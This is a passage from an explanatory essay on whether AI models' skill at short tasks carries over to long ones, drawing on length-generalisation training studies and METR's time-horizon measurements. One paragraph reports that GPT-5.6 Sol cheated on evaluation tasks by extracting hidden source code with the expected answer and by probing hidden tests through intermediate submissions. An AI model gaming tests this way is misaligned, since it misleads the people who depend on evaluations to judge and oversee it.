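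In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) left more of the work to the model. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a fixed-length code. Software did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 calls to it in the right order and copy four large numbers correctly from each stage to the next. Of the 34 runs that produced a code, 21 (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs, some of them aborted development runs, never produced one. The rate is 20% when they are included.

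An accuracy of 99% per call would give a 14% success rate. Pai and Xian did not measure the model's accuracy on isolated calls, so this comparison doesn't show that the model beat the baseline. Success collapsed when they removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, whereas deleting old reasoning did no harm in the running sum. The model apparently needed that reasoning to keep track of its place in the procedure. *LEAD* (2026) reaches a similar compromise for long puzzles. Isolating each step keeps execution stable, but the model still needs some nearby context to correct errors.

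### Results below, at and above the baseline

A model that meets the baseline performs each step as well in a long task as in a short one. On the cheap-transfer view, models should at least meet this baseline, and developers could then extend the length of tasks models can complete just by improving their accuracy on short ones. On the long-training view, a model that hasn't practiced on long tasks should fall below the baseline.

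Many models fall below this baseline. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the baseline predicts 33.0%, but the model completed 22.2%. The reason for a shortfall matters more than its size when judging whether long tasks need long training. If showing the model less of its history or letting it think closes the gap, the shortfall is weak evidence that they do. It would be stronger evidence if the gap closed only after training on full-length tasks.

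A model can beat the baseline without having an additional skill, such as repairing errors. Suppose it gets every step right on half of its tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy is 99%, so the baseline for 100 steps is 37%. But it actually succeeds on 57% of tasks, because its failures are concentrated in the harder half. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) proves a general version of this and finds the same pattern in a simulated household.

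In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on chains of 20 linked jobs involving software services. They work at Postman, which makes tools for connecting such services. Multiplying the success rates on the separate jobs predicted that 41% of the chains would succeed, but 74% did. Some of the difference probably comes from the grading, which checked only the final result and the earlier jobs it depended on. Successful runs typically took 14 calls, fewer than one per job, so the models evidently did not do all 20 jobs separately.

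A result above the baseline is evidence that skill at short tasks extends to long ones with little extra training, but only if the researchers can rule out these explanations and the model had little practice at that length. Even then, on tasks like the running sum and the Tower of Hanoi, the result would be evidence only about execution. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where a model also has to decide what to do next.

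## Training on short chains and testing on longer ones

Outsiders rarely know how long a commercial model's training episodes were, but in four studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers chose how long the training episodes were and then tested the models on longer tasks.

Researchers have studied this kind of extrapolation, called length generalisation, since at least 2019. According to *h1*, most of the earlier work used small-scale tasks and did not examine reinforcement learning of reasoning models. The title of a 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues states a typical finding: *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization but Not Robustly*.

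### From four steps to sixteen

Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, had models process tables with software tools that sort rows, filter rows, select columns or change the numbers in a column. Each task was a chain of 4, 8 or 16 operations, and each operation used the table the previous one had produced. At every step the model saw all the tables made so far and two fully specified operations, only one of which was the correct next step. It had to choose one and write the command for it. The software did the calculations and rejected wrong commands without changing any table. The model could make up to twice as many tool calls as the task required.

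The team trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B to imitate 800 correct actions, drawn from 200 four-step tasks, 100 eight-step tasks or 50 sixteen-step tasks.

| Training of the 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-step tasks solved | 8-step tasks solved | 16-step tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on these tasks | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 4-step tasks only | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tasks of the length tested | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

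The model scored perfectly on four-step tasks, so the compounding baseline predicts near-perfect performance on eight-step ones. The model instead solved 5 of 20 eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones. The samples are small, and the eight-step result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 47%. The team repeated the four-step training five times and got perfect four-step scores each time, but tested only one of those models on longer tasks.

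To find out where the model went wrong, Nie and colleagues also tested each step separately. They put the model in a correct intermediate state, recorded its next action, and moved it to the next correct state whatever it had answered. On eight-step tasks, it chose correctly 68.8% of the time in steps 5 to 8. If the first four steps are perfect and the other four succeed independently at that rate, the chance of completing the task is

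1⁴ × 0.688⁴ = 0.224

or about 22%, close to the 25% observed.

The agreement is a little surprising, because the calculation allows no retries and the real runs did. After four perfect steps, the model still had 12 calls for the remaining four operations. If each call had an independent 68.8% chance of being right, it would have finished 99.8% of the time. When the model chose the wrong operation, it must usually have repeated that choice, even after seeing the error message. This is plausible, since the researchers had the model always give its most probable answer.

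On a second set of 20 tasks, accuracy fell from 99% in the first four steps to 75% in the next four, then 61%, then 53%. Multiplying the accuracies for each step predicts success on 30% of eight-step tasks and 0.3% of sixteen-step tasks. The model solved 8 of 20 at eight steps and none at sixteen. The model's own earlier mistakes can't explain the falling accuracy, because each test started from a correct state.

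By the later steps, more tables have accumulated. When the researchers hid the contents of every table except the one needed next, the same model solved all 20 eight-step tasks and 18 of the 20 sixteen-step tasks, with no further training. This was partly a hint, since the evaluator used the correct answer to decide what to show. But on another set of sixteen-step tasks, the model solved only 7 of 20 when it was told which table was relevant and could still see all of them. When it was shown only the two newest tables, which can be chosen without knowing the answer, it solved none of the tasks in that set and 4 of 20 in yet another set.

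Longer prompts alone don't seem to be the cause. Adding eight irrelevant tables to eight-step tasks more than quadrupled the prompt length, but the number solved fell only from 8 to 7. The model had apparently learned a way of choosing operations that stopped working as intermediate results accumulated.

Four-step tasks barely exercise this skill, which is a fair point in favor of the long-training view. But the model learned it from only 50 sixteen-step tasks. The model got feedback on every action, so Cotra's multiplier did not apply, and training on sixteen-step tasks took no more actions than training on four-step ones.

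Models trained on full-length tasks could be just as sensitive to changes in how a task was displayed. Three models trained on sixteen-step tasks in the compact view each solved all 50 test tasks in that view, but none of the same 50 when all the tables were visible, even though the number of steps was the same. A model can therefore fail on a long task because the display is unfamiliar, and a test that varies only the length will not reveal this.

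### Practice on single steps

Four steps already make a short chain, so a stricter test of the view that short-task skill transfers easily to long tasks trains a model on single steps and then gives it a chain. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* reports such a test using data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information. One model practised single operations, such as inserting a number at a given place in a list. Another practised sequences of operations and had to report the final state. Both trained on problems of length 5 to 10 for the same number of training steps, and earned a reward only for a correct final answer. They were then tested on problems up to length 30.

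Training the main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on single operations made it better at them, but helped only marginally with sequences of insertions and hardly at all with mixed sequences, in which insertions and deletions alternated. Training on sequences improved performance on long sequences, including those longer than any in training, and made the model about as good at single operations as training on single operations alone did. The researchers found the same pattern for mixed sequences in two other models, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

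The difference was largest in a task where the model had to work out several branches and then merge the results. All the models were almost perfect at the individual operations, but the accuracy of the model trained only on those operations fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. The model trained on sequences did much better, though its accuracy also declined sharply.

The comparison slightly favours the sequence-trained model. Each sequence contains several operations, so that model got more practice at the operations in the same number of training steps. The extra practice can't explain the result on the branching task, where there was almost nothing left to learn about the operations.

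The study explains the asymmetry with a bound:

chance that a chain fails ≤ C × error rate on single steps

C measures how well the single-step training covers the situations that arise in a chain. For a chain of T steps, C is at least T, and it is larger if some of those situations are rare in training. With a 1% error rate, the best possible guarantee is therefore that no more than 20% of twenty-step chains fail. If a common situation in the chain never came up in training, there is no guarantee. Conversely, if a wrong first step always ruins the chain, a model that completes 95% of chains must get at least 95% of first steps right. Because these are worst-case results, they are consistent with models transferring well but don't predict that any will.

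*R-HORIZON* (2025) tested models on whole mathematics problems instead of single operations. Its main training experiments used R1-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems raised the model's average on four mathematics tests from 66.4% to 74.3%. On chained versions of the same tests, where every answer in a chain had to be right, the average rose only from 20.1% to 21.3%.

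The pairs made from AIME 2024 problems are the clearest case. Training raised the model's score on single problems from 48.3% to 57.9%, which raised the compounding baseline for a pair from 23% to 34%, but the actual score on pairs only went from 16.4% to 16.7%. In a longer run of ordinary reinforcement learning, pairs did improve, by 9.1% compared with 36.6% for single problems. This suggests that training on single problems can help with chains but is an inefficient way to improve at them.

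Part of the difficulty is dividing effort among the problems, which a model has no reason to learn if it has only seen one problem at a time. Models used too many tokens on the first problems in a chain, and many stopped before answering every problem. They mostly checked their work within the current problem and seldom went back to an earlier one. Very few errors came from the small calculations that linked the problems.

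### Chains made from short problems

Both *R-HORIZON* and *h1* went on to train models on chains, which a program can assemble from existing short problems. In one *R-HORIZON* example, the answer to the first problem is 809, and the second problem gives the duration of a walk in hours as that answer minus 805. The solver has to find 809 to work out that the walk takes four hours. Developers can make chains as long as they like without writing new problems or worked solutions.

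One flaw in R-Horizon's chains is that the link between problems always restores the number in the original problem, so a model that remembers a published problem may answer it without solving the previous one. Models often got the last answer right after getting an earlier one wrong, and the researchers suspect the test problems had leaked into the training data.

Training on chains still worked far better than training on single problems. The average score on chained tests reached 36.5% after training on pairs and 43.2% after training on chains of four. When the researchers rewarded the model only if both answers in a pair were right, instead of just the last, training on pairs alone raised the average to 40.2%. Training on pairs also raised the model's score on single problems to 76.1%, slightly higher than training on single problems did.

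Chains of eight MATH500 problems test length transfer because no training chain was longer than four. The model solved 11.8% of them before training and 8.4% after training on single problems. Training on pairs raised this to 21.4%, and training on chains of four raised it to 50.6%. Training on chains of two and four therefore improved results on longer chains, and it helped more when the training chains were closer to the test length.

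*h1* trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chains of grade-school word problems, using a curriculum that began with single problems and added one at a time up to chains of five, with 200 chains and 200 training steps at each length. Each attempt earned a reward only if the last answer was right. The table compares this with other training that used the same amount of computation, and with the same curriculum stopped at chains of three.

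| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Curriculum up to three | 84.9% | 56.2% | 37.8% | 15.6% | 8.6% |
| Curriculum up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

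Training a model on chains of up to three problems raised its score on chains of five from 3.6% to 8.6%, about four fifths of the gain from training on chains of up to five. Much of this improvement probably came from solving the first three problems more reliably. Before training, the model solved chains of four a third as often as chains of three, and after training on chains of up to three, it solved them 41% as often. The skill needed for the fourth problem therefore improved, but less than the overall score suggests.

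Full training nearly tripled the model's success rate on chains of five problems, but only to 9.8%. Its 86% accuracy on single problems gives a compounding baseline of 47% (0.86^5).

The paper also reports gains on tests that contained no artificial chains. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems. The exam has 30 problems, so the model gained only about one and a half correct answers. On a set of logic puzzles, the score rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while ordinary training lowered it to 12.4%. Scores rose by about three points on long documents and fell slightly on geometry.

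The pass@k test gave stronger evidence that the model had learned something new. The curriculum-trained model still outperformed the original on chains of six to eight problems when each model had 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on single problems did not produce this advantage.

Extra computation on short examples can partly replace long ones, at least over the small range tested. In a four-stage version of the curriculum, the team cut the number of four-problem chains from 100 to 25 and added short problems to keep the total constant. Accuracy on chains of four fell from 16.6% to 15.5%, and training took about a third more tokens.

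### Why full-length training starves for reward

Training only on chains of five left the model worse at them than no training at all. The proof in *h1* that such training needs exponentially many attempts explains why. Suppose that step j succeeds with probability q_j once all the earlier steps are right. A chain of H steps then earns its reward with probability

s = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_H

The training algorithm uses a batch of N attempts to estimate which way to adjust the model. For long chains, the signal-to-noise ratio of this estimate is proportional to N × s, so N must grow in proportion to 1/s to keep the ratio constant.

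A model that gets each step right half the time would get all ten steps of a problem right, and so earn a reward, in one attempt out of 1,024 on average. The *h1* experiments used groups of 16 attempts at the same problem. About 98% of such groups would contain no success, leaving the model nothing to learn from. With twenty steps, about one attempt in a million would succeed.

Suppose the developer trains the model on one step until it gets that step right 99% of the time, then on two steps, and so on. When the model reaches chains of ten, it completes the first nine steps in 91% of attempts (0.99⁹). Even if it has a 50% chance of getting the tenth right, about 46% of attempts earn a reward. Most of the failures come from the tenth step, the one it has yet to learn.

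Longer chains still require larger batches, but only in proportion to their length. A model needs about 99% accuracy at each step to complete ten steps 90% of the time, and about 99.9% to complete a hundred steps as often. At 99% it makes one mistake in a hundred attempts at a step, and at 99.9% one in a thousand, so finding a mistake to learn from takes ten times as many attempts.

The proof assumes that each position in the chain needs its own skill, which training on shorter chains can't improve. This is part of what the long-training view claims, so the proof can't be used as evidence for that view. If some of the skill needed at later positions carries over from shorter chains, as the results for chains of four suggest, the curriculum requires even less training than the proof implies.

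The theory fits the failure of training only on chains of five, but not every result. It implies that training on a random mixture of lengths should work, though more slowly. In the experiment, however, such a mixture cut the model's score on pairs from 35.1% to 12.7%.

### Small models and artificial tasks

If the cheap-transfer view were true of these models, training on single steps alone should have done better. The results support the long-training view that practice with chains is necessary, but they support the cheap-transfer view on how much practice it takes. Training on 50 tasks or a few hundred chains made a large difference, and a program can produce the chains from short problems. Kim and colleagues' models, trained with shortened horizons, also solved somewhat longer puzzles. None of these results suggests a multiplier of a thousand or more.

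The models in the training experiments were small, and larger ones may transfer better. Nie and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B, a larger model of a newer generation, without training it on their table tasks. With all the tables visible, it solved 19 of 20 eight-step tasks and 16 of 20 sixteen-step tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model, also untrained on these tasks, solved one eight-step task and no sixteen-step tasks. The larger model made at least one wrong call in every sixteen-step run but usually recovered, which the small model trained on four-step tasks seldom did. The larger model had acquired most of what that small model lacked from its general training, which may have included long tasks.

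Large models still struggled with harder chains. *R-HORIZON* tested 25 reasoning models and found that larger ones generally lost less accuracy as chains grew, but DeepSeek-R1 fell from 87.3% on single AIME 2025 problems to 24.6% on chains of five, where the compounding baseline is about 51%. Qwen3-235B-Thinking fell from 92.3% to 29.2%, against a baseline of 67%. On the 2024 problems, the same model fell from 93.7% to 69.2%, close to its baseline of 72%. Memorization may have helped there, because the 2024 problems had been public for longer. These models are from 2025, and nobody outside the companies that make the strongest current models can repeat the training experiments on them.

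The results of a test in a less artificial setting fit neither view well. Nie and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter model in ScienceWorld, a text simulation in which an agent carries out simple science tasks such as boiling a substance or growing a plant. After training on tasks of at most 24 actions, the model completed 26 of 30 runs on short tasks, but only 5 of 30 on tasks of 41 to 100 actions. A version trained on a mixture of lengths chose the reference action more often on the long tasks (81% of the time, compared with 66%), but it completed no more of them, again 5 of 30, and did worse than the first version on short tasks. The training sets were tiny, and the long tasks included different kinds of work, so the failure can't be attributed to length alone.

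Chained problems are in some ways harder than real work. People don't normally solve five unrelated mathematics problems in one sitting without writing down the answers, and a harness could give the model each problem separately. In other ways they are much easier, because every chain specified the next step and had a single correct result, and the table tasks offered only two options at each step. A frontier model could therefore do well or badly on them for reasons that have little to do with its ability to complete a month-long project.

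The argument about reward is more likely to apply to frontier models, because it depends on a model's success rate and not its size. A stronger model can handle longer tasks before successes become rare, but its developers then face the same choice between waiting for rare successes and building up from shorter tasks. Chaining becomes less useful at that point. A script can join a hundred small bug fixes into one long exercise, but that gives a model no practice in deciding how to organise a large program, or in dealing with the consequences of that decision a month later.

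## Success rates as tasks grow from minutes to hours

METR has tested the strongest commercial models on tasks that are more like ordinary technical work than chains of puzzles or table operations are. The tasks take a skilled person from a second to more than 20 hours, and the length of the tasks that models can complete has grown very quickly. That growth alone is weak evidence for either view of how models come to handle long tasks. The pattern of their failures is slightly better evidence, though it is easy to misread.

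### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, uses a larger set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can grade all of them.

METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. The professionals are new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would be faster, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

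METR also requires a task to be a single coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand. The chained mathematics problems in *R-HORIZON* and *h1* would hardly count as long tasks under this requirement.

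Each model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and β is how steeply the curve falls. The value of h is the 50% time horizon. Setting the success rate to 80% gives the other usual reading:

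80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. With β = 0.6, it is only a tenth.

Both readings come from the same two fitted numbers, so they are not independent measurements. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) points out that improving on long tasks that a model mostly fails can lower its 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the whole curve. He also warns against interpreting a four-hour horizon as four hours of unsupervised work, since models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve.

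### The series and its limits

| Model | 50% time horizon | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | January 2026 |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | March 2026, corrected |
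| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours, if cheating counts as failure | June 2026 |

METR (2026) calculated from its January figures that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. In March it removed a penalty on steep curves from its fitting procedure, because the penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. This correction lowered the January figures for newer models by up to 20%.

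METR has too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. The January suite contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The Decoder reports that only five tasks were designed to take 16 hours or longer, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. A few tasks can therefore change the result substantially. When Alexander Barry of METR (2026) left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few public machine-learning tasks, which Anthropic said it had not trained on.

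Cheating makes the estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even less certain. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR (2026) normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR considers none of these figures robust, and judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

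The human times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that four in five individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is therefore better established than the horizons, unless METR used more skilled people on harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

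A tenfold increase in task length adds much more difficulty for models at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose roughly as METR had assumed outside that range, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's time horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so part of the increase from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably required little improvement in ability.

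In November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were still weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding.

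Models also do worse on real work inside AI companies than on METR's suite. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents in October completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached a 50% success rate on METR's suite at a task length of about 11 hours. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizons greatly overstate what models can do in messy real work. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, so the gap can't be attributed to length alone, but it is a good reason not to read the table as a record of completed research projects.

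### Why the rising trend fits both views

One explanation for the rising time horizon is that short-task skill carries over to long tasks with little extra training, so models last longer as they make fewer mistakes per step. Another is that developers train models on longer and longer episodes. They probably have done this, since research published in 2025 and 2026 includes training attempts of hundreds of turns and several hours, and Kwa notes that companies train extensively on tasks a program can grade, which is the kind METR uses. But the companies mostly don't disclose how long their training episodes are.

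The size of the increase doesn't settle the matter either. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon grew about 205-fold. Effective computation grew roughly a thousandfold over the same period, based on the rate of 10.7-fold a year that Astral Codex Ten reported. So developers could have lengthened training in proportion to the horizon, even if this required the full increase in computation implied by Cotra's multiplier, though larger models will have used some of the growth.

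Success rates on long tasks would be more informative if we knew the length of the tasks each model was trained on. Success on half of all 12-hour tasks would be strong evidence that skill at short tasks extends to long ones with little training on long ones if the developer had never trained the model on anything that would take a person more than 20 minutes, but almost no evidence if it had trained the model on thousands of 12-hour tasks.

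### A constant rate of failure

The curve of success against length offers another kind of evidence. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked why a model that can do an eight-hour task can't do a sixteen-hour one, which looks like one eight-hour task after another. He proposed that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of the work, measured in human time:

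success rate = (1/2)^(t/T)

T is the model's half-life, which is also its 50% horizon. This is the compounding baseline, except that task length is measured in minutes of human work instead of steps. For example, a model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The formula fixes the relation between the two horizons:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322

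METR measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate as 80% on 15-minute tasks and 50% on 59-minute tasks. The ratio of those lengths is 0.25, and a constant failure rate predicts about 0.32. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. People fit the prediction less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would give them about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the figures might combine people of different abilities.

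Claude Opus 4.5 departed much further from the constant-failure-rate formula. On METR's original suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, or 0.09 times the 50% horizon. The formula would have put it at 93 minutes.

### A failure rate that seems to fall

The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients last, allows the failure rate to change:

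success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ sets how long tasks can be before failure becomes likely, and the shape k sets how the failure rate changes. With k = 1 it stays constant. Above 1 it rises, as in a part that wears out, and below 1 it falls. Taking logarithms at the two horizons and dividing one equation by the other removes λ:

(27 minutes / 289 minutes)^k = 0.322

k = ln 0.322 / ln 0.0934 = −1.133 / −2.371 = 0.48

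The failure rate is proportional to t^(k−1), or t^(−0.52) here, so it drops by about 30% each time t doubles. Read literally, this means Opus 4.5 becomes less likely to fail at any given moment the longer it works.

A mix of easy and hard tasks can lift a model above the compounding baseline and produce nearly the same curve even if the model's failure rate doesn't fall during a task. Suppose 40% of tasks are hard for the model, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and 60% are easy, with a half-life of 18 hours. The failure rate within each group is constant.

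| Task length in human time | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve, k = 0.48 | Mix of hard and easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% | 92% | 97% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 6% | 26% | 29% |

Nearly all the successes on long tasks in the mix come from the easy group, where failure is rare, so the average failure rate falls. Ord had described this effect in a footnote to his original paper.

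METR's results show clear signs of such a mix. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, all six attempts would succeed on only one task in 64. METR also records only a pass or a fail for each whole attempt. The falling failure rate is therefore inferred from comparing short tasks with long ones, and the curve could look like this even if models don't grow more reliable during a single run.

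Success rates on OpenAI's research tasks show a similarly slow decline as tasks get longer. In October, its agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. If agents failed at a constant rate throughout a task, doubling its length would square the success rate, so they would succeed at 21% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. They actually succeeded at 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, and the actual rate was 13%.

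Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to METR's results for each model, using all the tasks instead of two readings, and the results support the general finding. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, which means the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for people. Stronger models had lower failure rates overall, but their k was no closer to the human value. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that this evidence told against a constant rate.

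Barry expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low k because the gap between its 50% and 80% horizons was wide, but the full fit gave a value like those of other models, which cluster around 0.6. A value near 0.6 would put its 80% horizon at about 44 minutes instead of 27. Part of the explanation may be that both horizons come from METR's logistic curve, which is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. Barry showed this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about a tenth to more than a fifth. Occasional failures on trivial tasks can therefore make it seem that a model's failure rate falls steeply over hours.

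If models became unreliable on tasks longer than those they had trained on, we might expect the failure rate to rise with length, which would put k above 1. Values below 1 are therefore slightly more probable if skill at short tasks extends readily to long ones. But the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1, because a mix of tasks can hide a rising failure rate within each task, and the models may well have trained on tasks of several hours.

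The choice of curve matters more for people who need reliable systems. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the tasks a model can complete 99% of the time are only one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on the logistic. Kwa estimates that measuring this 99% length would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, more than METR's whole suite contains.

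### Five explanations for failures on long tasks

In 2026 a METR researcher listed five possible reasons why models do worse on longer tasks. The researcher thought it was fairly clear that the gap arose because developers train models on more short tasks than long ones, but which ability the trained models lack remained uncertain. Whether models could learn that ability from short tasks depends on which ability it is.

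Long tasks tend to be vaguer and to require more taste. A one-minute programming task may involve writing a single ten-line function. An eight-hour task involves design choices that are hard to score, and a month-long one often involves finding out what someone wants. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, which suggests that models are weak at this kind of work. METR's *Notes* also describes a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that had passed automatic tests.

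This explanation would favour the long-training view if people acquire taste mainly by living with the consequences of their early decisions. Researchers could separate the effect of vagueness from that of length by giving models vague and precise versions of tasks at each length. If models did as badly on vague ten-minute tasks as on long ones, length would not be the cause, and short examples with good feedback might be enough to teach the missing judgement. METR's finding that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments hints at this, since scoring them is presumably not a very long task.

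Models may also fail long tasks simply because they lack specialised knowledge. Many of METR's long tasks are challenges in cryptography or machine learning, and a model without the required expertise will fail them however well it can sustain a project. This would fit the view that skill at short tasks carries over to long ones with little extra training, since a model could learn the missing technique from text or short exercises. Researchers could test this explanation by putting the technique in the instructions and seeing whether the long task becomes easy.

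The METR researcher doubted that expertise explains much of METR's results, because models know these fields well. But the kind of work matters. Claude Opus 4.6 solved one public machine-learning task on every attempt, while Opus 4.5 had always failed it, and improved greatly on three others. All four tasks rewarded the model for optimising something, so getting better at optimisation made it seem better at handling long tasks. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, though the tasks may also have differed in length.

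Ord's original formula treats failures as random. If they are, better accuracy on short tasks would be enough to reduce them, which would support the view that skill at short tasks extends easily to long ones. Repeating the same task many times shows how much randomness contributes, because random failures should be mixed with successes. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, so chance accounts for some of the failures and something about the particular task accounts for much of the rest.

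A single failure rate per human minute also can't explain why the horizon depends so much on the subject. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to tasks such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models read screens poorly. Human minutes are also a poor measure of how many steps a model takes, because models often write in one go what a person would write and revise in stages.

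The researcher's fourth explanation is drift from the training distribution, the range of situations a model met in training. A model may have to work through tens of millions of tokens when its training attempts were far shorter, and its context fills with its own output, including mistakes that can lead to more mistakes. This explanation would support the long-training view most directly. To test it separately, researchers could stop a long run halfway and give the remaining work to a fresh copy of the model, with the files and a short, accurate summary. If the fresh copy did much better on the same remaining work, the long history was hurting performance.

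Even that result would not prove that long training is necessary, because developers could build regular fresh starts into the harness. A reader of the researcher's post commented that, as far as they knew, training attempts still fit within a single context window, so models get no practice at deciding what to write down before the window fills. If that is right, and good summaries written by people keep long runs from failing, the missing skill is note-taking. Exercises with a deliberately small window might teach it without any long tasks.

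The last explanation is poor management of time and resources. A model can write a simple script without a plan, but in eight hours of machine-learning experiments it has to divide the remaining time and computing power among competing ideas to get the best result. Models are bad at judging how long things take, and they often persist with a failing approach. The researcher thought people neglect this explanation.

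It would favour the long-training view to the extent that short tasks never require such choices. But developers can create the same pressure in short tasks, for instance by allowing ten minutes for three experiments that take five minutes each. Researchers could train one group of models on these exercises and another on equally short tasks with no time limit, then give both groups the eight-hour task. If the first group did clearly better, that would show that models can learn to manage their time over eight hours from ten-minute exercises.

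## Software projects that would take people months

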